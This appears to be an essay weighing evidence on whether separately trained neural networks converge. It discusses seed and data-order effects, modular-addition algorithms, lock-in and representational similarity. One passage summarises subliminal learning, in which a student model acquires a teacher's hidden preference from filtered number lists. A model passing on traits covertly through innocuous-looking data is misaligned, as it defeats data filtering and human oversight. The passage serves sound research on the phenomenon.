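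Li and colleagues trained networks with 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For each combination, they tried five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All the networks scored at least 99 percent on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers. A network that always followed the counting rule would score 0 percent, and one that always followed the nesting rule would score 100. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, most often moved this score by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

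Training history mattered, but only within limits. Most of the networks fell into recognisable groups, mainly counters and nesters. A third group, of 18 one-layer networks, judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. Design often had more influence than chance. For example, no one-layer network learned nesting, and every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count. Every LSTM, an older architecture that reads its input one item at a time, leaned towards nesting. Two teams that choose the same architecture and settings are therefore less likely to end up with different systems by chance.

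The order of the training data can determine whether a network learns a task at all. In *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), the task is addition modulo 9,973, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches 9,973, like the hours on a clock. LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer on 300,000 sums, about 0.3 percent of all possible ones. The training runs used the same starting weights, sums and procedure, and differed only in the order of the sums.

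| Order of the sums | Result on new sums |
|---|---|
| Freshly shuffled for every pass | 0.30 percent correct after 5,000 passes |
| One random order, repeated | 99.5 percent after 659 passes |
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99 | 99.5 percent after 487 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | No better than guessing after 5,000 passes |

The freshly shuffled network memorised all its training sums without learning to add. The difference is striking, but it comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, LeDoux, who ran the freshly shuffled and answer-sorted versions with only one seed each. The training data were also extremely scarce. On a clock with 97 hours, where the network saw about a quarter of the possible sums, every order worked except sorting by the answer. So the order decided the outcome when the examples gave too little information, and mattered much less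 when they gave enough.

LeDoux also estimated that about 85 percent of each pass's gradient depended on the order, even with fresh shuffling. But fresh shuffling sends the effects of order in a different direction on each pass, so they largely cancel out and affect the finished network less than that figure suggests. Repeating one order lets them build up. Shuffling is ordinary practice, so training is usually more like the urn in which accidents get corrected.

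### Whether the differences matter

Li and colleagues' networks differed on unfamiliar inputs, where we would expect a general system to do well. However, the researchers had deliberately removed every string on which the possible rules disagreed. If they had included a few thousand strings like "))((", counting would no longer have fitted the data. Broader training data rule out more such alternatives, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that agents able to achieve enough goals must agree closely about how their environment works. So the second premise is weakest for the most general systems.

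Even data that nobody designed to be ambiguous can leave gaps in what a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the same examples each time and changing only the random seed. On ordinary test sentences, the 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither follows from the other, they scored between 0 and 66.2 percent. All 100 started from the same pre-trained weights, so this variation arose entirely during fine-tuning, the short final stage of training. BERT is small by today's standards, and a leading model would be very unlikely to make this mistake. This suggests better training can close a particular gap, though it may leave others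 that nobody has thought to test.

Networks can also differ internally when their outputs are nearly identical. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) studied small networks that draw a picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked pictures they liked and the site produced variations on the networks behind them. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull, although nobody had set out to draw one. The researchers then used ordinary gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull.

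Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured, entangled representation, because it encodes one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes up things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

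If the route to a skill affects what a system can do next, that matters to general intelligence. But the main evidence for this comes from a handful of pictures and very small networks. It also compares two routes that were designed to be different. One relied on people's choices without a fixed target, and the other used gradient descent towards a known picture. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two ordinary training runs with different seeds would differ as much.

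*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence about starting weights. The researchers prompted a language model to favour owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The preference generally did not transfer when the two models had different base models.

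A simplified version of their mathematical explanation shows why the starting weights matter. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the first model (the teacher) its preference, and let $J$ be the table of rates at which a model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$. If the second model (the student) starts from the original weights, a training step that reduces the squared difference moves its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

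$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,|J\Delta|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so whatever the training examples are about, the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move in that direction at all. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues confirmed this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a student network to copy its teacher's outputs on pictures of random noise, using only outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student learned to recognise digits, but only if it had the same starting weights as the teacher. Reordering the student's units would not have stopped it from learning, so the students that failed must have differed from the teacher in more than the order of their units. Two networks can therefore be equally good at a task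 and respond quite differently to the same further training.

This is good evidence that training history has hidden effects. It is less clear whether training history limits convergence in general intelligence, because lists of random-looking numbers are an unusual way to teach. Two student models with different starting weights could presumably both learn geography from an ordinary textbook.

### Clocks and pizzas

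Addition on a clock is the best test of whether different training histories lead to different methods, because several groups have examined the same small networks in detail. On a 12-hour clock, $10 + 3 = 1$. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58, and concluded that the networks had found different algorithms.

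In both algorithms, the network places the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. A network can add the angles by multiplying coordinates, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.

In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and needs no multiplication of this kind. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 15 degrees gives 30, so the answer is again 1. For any sum, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre that corresponds to the right answer, and the network has to identify which "slice" contains the midpoint.

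The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of a 12-hour clock, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. We can see this in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer $c$ for the sum $a + b$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

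Here $w = 2\pi k/59$, and the frequency $k$ is the number of places between consecutive numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks towards zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. A network can compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle won't be opposite on the others. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 percent of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4 percent.

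Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with a version whose attention to each number was fixed. For single circles in the fixed-attention version, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. The standard version behaved more like a clock. Varying attention strength and network width produced sharp switches between the two methods, and some networks learned more complicated solutions. This is evidence that small changes lead to different methods, but attention and width are design choices, so two teams that agreed on a design would have removed much of the difference.

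Later work suggests that the methods are less different than they look. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow one abstract procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

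Exact clues of this kind aren't available for 59, because it is a prime number. Instead, each circle gives a rough clue that the answer lies somewhere along a certain arc. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so a few rough clues together leave only one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and the networks they trained fitted this prediction well. When they replaced the activity of individual units with simple waves fitted to it, most of the networks remained just as accurate, across many seeds and settings and with one to four layers.

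The description by McCracken and colleagues yields predictions that could have turned out to be false, such as how many circles a network will use. This answers the objection that any two methods look the same if we describe them vaguely enough. "Work out the answer from the inputs", for example, covers every adding machine ever built but doesn't yield such predictions. The description still leaves out a lot of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a recipe for searching a maze, which programmers can carry out with quite different code.

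A follow-up study, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), found similarities in the details as well. The researchers took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and, in each network's first layer after attention, grouped the units by frequency. In both networks, the activity of such a group formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The two networks are probably not identical throughout, because Zhong and colleagues had measured a real difference in their final scores. Another design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, was clearly different and formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

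Training history can still determine which frequencies a network uses. When LeDoux sorted the sums by their remainders on division by 99, the strongest frequency was 101 with all six seeds, although each seed also changed the starting weights and the sample of sums. That frequency comes from the sorting, since 9,973 divided by 99 is about 101. The network trained in one repeated random order learned other frequencies. The order also had a real but small effect on behaviour. Over the last 100 passes, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points with the repeated random order, compared with 0.94 with the sorted order.

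Networks with different training histories mostly learn the same abstract method for clock addition but carry it out differently. This is evidence that path dependence doesn't always produce different methods. But each sum in clock addition has one right answer, and a 59-hour clock has only 3,481 sums. Writing a novel or running a hospital leaves more room for different methods that work equally well.

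### Whether training forgets its starting point

The strongest experimental case against lasting path dependence comes from image recognition. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, using 25 scales for the random starting weights and ten seeds for each scale. With plain gradient descent and small steps, the networks labeled at least 99.5 percent of the training pictures correctly at every scale. But on new pictures, average accuracy was 85.0 percent for the smallest starting weights and 58.6 percent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed this gap, so longer training alone did not erase the influence of the starting weights.

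Other training procedures narrowed or closed the gap between networks that started at different scales. Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, cut it from about 26 percentage points to about 4. Larger steps combined with weight decay nearly closed it, and a standard, well-tuned recipe closed it completely, with an accuracy of 94.2 percent. The settings that made the networks good at the task also removed the influence of the starting scale. If this holds more widely, competition to build better systems will also tend to reduce the effect of their starting points.

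Weight decay shows how this can happen. Suppose the step size is $\eta$ and the strength of the decay is $\lambda$. Apart from any changes due to the data, each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $K$ steps the fraction of its starting value that remains is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K \approx e^{-\eta\lambda K}$$

If $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.01, about 37 percent remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000. If both are ten times smaller, about 95 percent remains after 50,000 steps. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten.

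Training can erase the effect of the starting weights' size without erasing every other effect they have. In the example with low points at 1 and −1, mild weight decay moves both points slightly closer to zero, but a run that starts on the positive side still ends there. Das and colleagues measured average accuracy at each scale, not whether networks with different seeds made the same mistakes or used the same method. Li and colleagues' networks would also have passed a test of ordinary accuracy, and many were trained with weight decay.

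For language models, the most useful evidence is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compares 50 complete pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. A few runs went badly wrong, but in general their test results and the linguistic information they encoded developed in very similar ways. This evidence favours convergence, and it comes from a much more realistic test than experiments with strings of brackets.

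These models are still small. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 400 times as many as the largest of them, and Li and colleagues' networks had at most 153,000. They expect larger scale to reduce random variation without eliminating it, but they didn't test this. Nor can we assume that larger networks always retain less of their starting conditions, since Das and colleagues found that larger batches made their networks retain more of the starting scale, and very deep networks with large starting weights often failed to train properly. We would learn far more from comparing several full training runs of a leading model, but that would be extremely expensive.

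Selection might remove differences that training leaves behind. Suppose a company trains ten networks to recognize balanced brackets and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary strings. All ten score at least 99 percent, so the score is almost no help in telling whether a network counts brackets or checks their nesting. Once customers start sending in strings like "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't balanced, the counting networks will fail visibly, and the company can retrain or replace them. Selection therefore acts on differences that lead to failures somebody notices. Developers have no reason to remove one of two methods that work equally well, and they may preserve differences that different customers want.

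The first premise is well supported, at least for small networks. The second is supported mainly by cases where the data allowed more than one solution. The third is the most doubtful, because good training procedures remove some effects of training history and nobody has shown that important differences between random seeds persist at the largest scale.

### Lock-in across the field

The evidence so far concerns separate runs of the same design. The choice between designs can also be path dependent. When one design gains an early lead, people build tools for it and others adopt it, which gives the next team a reason to choose it too. Lock-in occurs when an early choice becomes too hard to reverse, so it persists whether or not it was the best one.

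The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a version for AI, teams might choose between two designs, A and B. Half the teams value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Every earlier user of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Teams arrive one at a time in random order and pick whichever design is worth more to them.

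At first, each team follows its own preference, and the lead changes hands as it would in a series of coin tosses. But once A is more than 20 users ahead, its popularity is worth more than 2 points, which outweighs the preference for B, so every team picks A from then on. On average, one design or the other gets this far ahead after $21^2 = 441$ teams have chosen. Each design wins half the time, although the designs and the teams are the same in every history.

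Within each history, everybody ends up using the same design, but a rerun could just as easily have produced the other one. Lock-in can therefore lead to a single form that is not canonical. The Pólya urn behaves similarly if we strengthen its reinforcement by making the chance of drawing a colour proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour. After some point, every ball drawn has the same colour, but that colour varies between runs.

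The winning design need not be the better one. Suppose design A is worth 10 to the first team that uses it and gains 0.1 with each further team, while design B starts at 8 and gains 0.5. After 100 teams, A would be worth about 20 and B about 58. But the first team chooses A, which makes A slightly more attractive to the second, and no team ever tries B. This happens without any bad luck, because each team makes a sensible choice for itself and none has a reason to use B early on, when it is worth less, to build up the experience that would improve it.

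Hardware is a likely source of lock-in for AI. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential ideas decades before neural networks became dominant, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. Graphics processors, which companies had developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at performing many multiplications at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Chip makers then began designing hardware for neural networks, which made it more expensive to try anything that works differently.

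Goldfeder and colleagues make a related complaint about the models that run on this hardware. They write that "homogeneity kills research", because concentrating on models that produce text one piece at a time narrows the search for alternatives and slows progress. They also reject the idea that any architecture could be final, since AI would stop developing once somebody found it. They want researchers to aim at many different specialisms, which would reward different designs. They don't compare the current architecture with an equally well-funded rival, so their complaint gives reason to suspect lock-in but doesn't establish it.

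The history of AI also shows that lock-in can be broken. Before 2017, most systems for translating text read it one word after another. Transformers replaced them within a few years, despite the tools and experience built up around the older designs. A new design can overcome a large lead if it is sufficiently better, or if the old one stops improving. In Arthur's model, the lead is permanent because its value keeps growing with every new user, but in practice later books of advice on a design probably add less than earlier ones.

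Transformers also suit graphics processors better than models that have to go through words in order, because they can process all the words of a training text at the same time. This advantage makes it harder to separate luck from merit. If graphics processors became cheap because of an accident in the history of video games, then the success of transformers is partly an accident too. But spreading work over many simple circuits may be the most efficient way to compute in any history, because physics limits how fast a single circuit can run. In that case, other civilisations without video games might also have built parallel processors, and designs suited to those processors would have had the same advantage.

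## Why separately built models resemble one another

Teams that all train transformers on graphics processors will produce models that share some features, whether transformers became popular through luck or merit. More surprisingly, models with different architectures also organise what they learn in similar ways, even when some were trained only on pictures and others only on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation that researchers have debated since.

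"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and have different training objectives, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network trained on enough of them would learn what the objects are like. If this is right, general AI will take one form in how it represents the world.

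### The evidence from pictures and text

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. They grouped the models by how well they handled a range of visual tasks and measured how similar the representations were within each group. The strongest models represented pictures in much the same way, while the weaker ones varied more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received only the pictures, and the language models only the captions. If a vision model placed a picture of a bridge close to a picture of a dam, the comparison checked whether a language model also placed their captions close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models'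 arrangement of the pictures. Language models with closer matches also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to distinguish cows from camels can rely on the colour of the ground, but this won't help it predict how the animal moves or what it eats. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a general system. The second is size. If there is a best representation for a given objective, a larger network is more likely to be able to form it. The third is a bias toward simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks and to keep each network from forming its own needlessly complicated representation.

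The argument from tasks is the most convincing of the three, and it fits the theorem that capable agents must have learned how their environment works. But it only reduces the number of possible representations, and more than one could remain. The argument from size assumes that a single best representation exists, and the argument from simplicity works only if the same things are simple for different networks.

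### Counting shared neighbours

The usual measure in this debate is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, we list the $k$ items closest to it in network A and the $k$ closest to it in network B, and work out what fraction of the two lists is the same. We then average over all $n$ items:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in network A, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

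Suppose each network represents an animal by a single number. Network A puts the husky at 0, the wolf at 1, the cow at 5, the horse at 7 and the camel at 10. Network B puts the wolf at 0, the husky at 4, the cow at 6, the horse at 7 and the camel at 15. With $k = 2$, the neighbours are:

| Animal | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, cow | cow, horse | 1 |
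| Wolf | husky, cow | husky, cow | 2 |
| Cow | horse, wolf | horse, husky | 1 |
| Horse | cow, camel | cow, husky | 1 |
| Camel | horse, cow | horse, cow | 2 |

The networks share 7 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the overlap is 0.7. Even two unrelated networks would average 0.5, because each animal's two neighbours come from only four others. In general, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours counted for each item and $n$ is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 items, it is 10/999, or about 0.01.

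Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on roughly a thousand pairs of pictures and captions. The highest overlap they found was about 0.16, meaning that the two models agreed, on average, on about 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. This is well above chance but far from complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably comes from the captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. The overlap rose when the researchers used more detailed captions for another set of pictures.

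### Resemblance by chance

Other measures compare all the distances or similarities at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which makes a table for each network of how similar every item is to every other item, then calculates how closely the two tables match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks are unrelated.

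One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. If a wide layer's activity is random, every picture is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to all the others. Two such tables look alike whatever the pictures show. The expected CKA between unrelated representations of $n$ items is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which their points spread out. With 1,024 items, two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.10 on average, and two with an effective dimension of 400 would score about 0.39. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

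Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a shuffling test. They compute the highest score over all pairs of layers as usual. Then they shuffle the captions, so that the picture of the bridge may now go with a caption about a frog, and compute the highest score again. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They repeat this many times and find a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

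$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$ and $0.10/0.60 \approx 0.17$. The large pair has a higher raw score, but it is less alike than the small pair relative to chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits the other after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A separate analysis of distances within small neighbourhoods found no agreement beyond chance. The researchers concluded that models are converging on which items are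 neighbours, but not on distances or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They found the same pattern with videos in place of pictures, though only the larger video models showed a clear trend.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest chance score, and these may not be the layers that really match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, and they could predict this drop from each model's features alone, without comparing models. When they used the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best match, calibrated CKA kept its original trend with size. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement "remains open". Because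 the trend depends so much on the choice of layers, it is weak evidence for either side.

### Relations and distances

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA is a global measure that depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences.

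They used minimum spanning trees as a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree links all the items with the smallest possible total length, like the shortest road network that connects every town. In the example with five animals, both networks' trees link husky to wolf, cow to horse and horse to camel. The fourth link is wolf to cow in network A and husky to cow in network B. The trees share three of their four links, so the overlap is 0.75.

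A study by You et al. examined 204 pairs of vision and language models and found that every pair agreed more than chance would predict on both neighbours and trees. Agreement on trees generally rose with the models' size, and pairs that agreed more on trees also tended to agree more on neighbours (rank correlation 0.968). They take this as evidence that models also converge on global structure, provided distances are ignored.

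Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees add much, since a minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the animal example are of this kind, as were about 88 percent of those in the real models they examined. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with size. So the evidence for convergence on global relations is much weaker than one would infer from a correlation of 0.968.

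You and colleagues then required the distances to agree too. They multiplied each shared link by a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln(d_A/d_B)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the item's distances in the two networks, after scaling, and $\tau$ is now a setting that makes the test stricter as it gets smaller.

| Setting $\tau$ | Weight if distances differ by 20 percent | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept |
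|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 85.6 percent | 83.0 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 39.2 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 5.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Agreement necessarily falls as $\tau$ shrinks, because the weights shrink too. At 0.01, even a difference of 1 percent removes most of a link's weight, so the last row shows only that the models do not agree very precisely. The more important result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. Larger models agree more than smaller ones about which items belong together, but their advantage is much smaller when the test measures how far apart the items are.

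Distances can differ because doubling one weight and halving another, as in the earlier three-unit network, can change a network's internal distances without changing its outputs. Testing on tasks would therefore not favour either version. Shi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Under idealised training, the starting weights affect the final distances, and more data does not remove the difference between two runs, but weight decay does. This is a small example of path dependence in something the task does not determine.

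Different objectives can have similar effects. Shi and colleagues analyse two learners that use different losses to learn which items tend to occur together. With unlimited data, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 in one learner could correspond to about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. The order is the same, so both learners find the same neighbours, but the proportions differ. These results apply to simplified models, and several predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on trained networks that did not meet the assumptions.

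Separately built models agree about broad categories but much less about fine distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models on much larger collections, including one with a million pairs of pictures and captions. Shi and colleagues report that the overlap in ten nearest neighbours collapsed there. In a collection of 1,024, ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent, so models can agree by putting dogs near other dogs. In a collection of a million, ten neighbours are the closest 0.001 percent, so models have to agree on which of thousands of dogs are most like a particular one. The overlap stays much more stable when the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection.

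### What the models may have in common

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest what the shared part might be. On their account, a representation is roughly a sum of the item's attributes, plus noise:

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$, the only term that is the same for every model, is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes item $X$ has, such as fur or four legs. $M(X)$ lists how important each attribute is to the model, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions in which the model encodes the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise.

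Separately built models may learn the same attributes but weight them differently, which would explain why they agree more about which things are neighbours than about the distances between them. A husky and a wolf share many attributes, so they will be close in any good model. How close they are depends on whether the model gives more weight to their shape or to the fact that only the husky is a pet.

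To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 representations from text, image and combined models and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a representation using a few features from a long list, here 32 to 128 out of 16,384. If the features correspond to attributes, they should match across models better than the original representations do. They usually did, especially between image and text models. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data. Correlations between different models' features were also thousands of standard deviations higher than they were after shuffling. That rules out chance, but it doesn't mean the features were nearly identical, because with enough data even a weak relationship can produce a difference this large.

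The amount of training data also matters. Different models shared more neighbours for common English words than for rare ones, and the shortfall for rarer words was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. Errors shrink at the same rate when we average more observations, so a word that is 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. The pattern also held when the researchers looked only at nouns.

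They also tried to predict the overlap of all 435 pairs of representations from properties of the models. Overlap tended to be higher when both models had a lot of training data and when both worked with text. It was lower between text models and image models. This supports the view that data and objectives both shape representations, but many of these properties occur together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. The models had at most 4 billion weights, so the leading models of 2026 could behave differently.

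### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Researchers have reported that different models' answers, like their representations, closely resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that when 25 language models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, the 1,250 answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The researchers used another model to convert each answer into a vector, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Across a wider set of open-ended requests, a single model's answers to the same request typically had an average similarity above 0.8. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

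*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these results and found that some of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Two answers about time will share words, length and tone even if one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity of answers to *different* requests, which is only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. It was typically between 0.70 and 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a method of choosing words that is meant to increase variety. So the models did repeat ideas, but high-scoring pairs were two or three times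 as common as in the proper baseline, a much smaller gap than the original comparison implied.

The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each model wrote in a way entirely its own, and from about 22 if the models did not differ. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for 25 different people.

The answers weren't diverse, however. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5 percent involved a river. A river also appeared in 90.2 percent of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, while the weaver that was supposed to form the second group appeared in only 3.3 percent. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. Asking for something unexpected made the answers more varied by several measures and the most common idea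 less dominant, but it did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

People might not do better, because the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use them because they suspected a language model had written most of them.

Agreement on wrong answers may be a better test of whether models are alike than agreement on right ones, because models that work differently can still both reach the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On questions with four options, they would do so about a third of the time by chance if the three wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. The paper found that models' errors do correlate, and that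 the correlation is substantially higher between models that share a developer or base architecture and between models that are individually more accurate.

The last of these findings is a kind of convergence, since better models are becoming more alike even where they are wrong. It also weakens the case for seeking second opinions from other models. But Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options may be closer to the right answer than others, so more accurate models would prefer them. Similarly, two good students may both forget the last step of a calculation and get the same wrong result without copying from each other.

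### One world or the same data

The two main explanations for these resemblances are that the models all represent the same world, and that their developers use the same architectures and much the same data, including text generated by other models. If the resemblance comes from shared architectures and data, it may last only as long as companies keep using the same ones, whereas a resemblance that comes from representing the same world should last even if they stop.

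Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the first explanation. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together and things that don't. Under suitable conditions, such a network comes to represent the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$, up to a constant, as their pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose huskies appear in 2 percent of scenes, snow in 10 percent, and both together in 1 percent. They occur together five times as often as they would by chance, so $K$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. If every event in the world produced exactly one distinct picture and exactly one distinct sentence, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, so both networks would arrive at 1.61.

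The condition is far from true, since the sentence "a dog in the snow" fits countless pictures, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to agree only on information that both kinds of data contain. Bangachev and colleagues add that the probabilities may differ between training sets, and that it is unclear whether the argument applies to language models that predict the next word. The probabilities also describe the world only indirectly, through the data. People photograph weddings much more often than queues, so a network learns what people choose to record.

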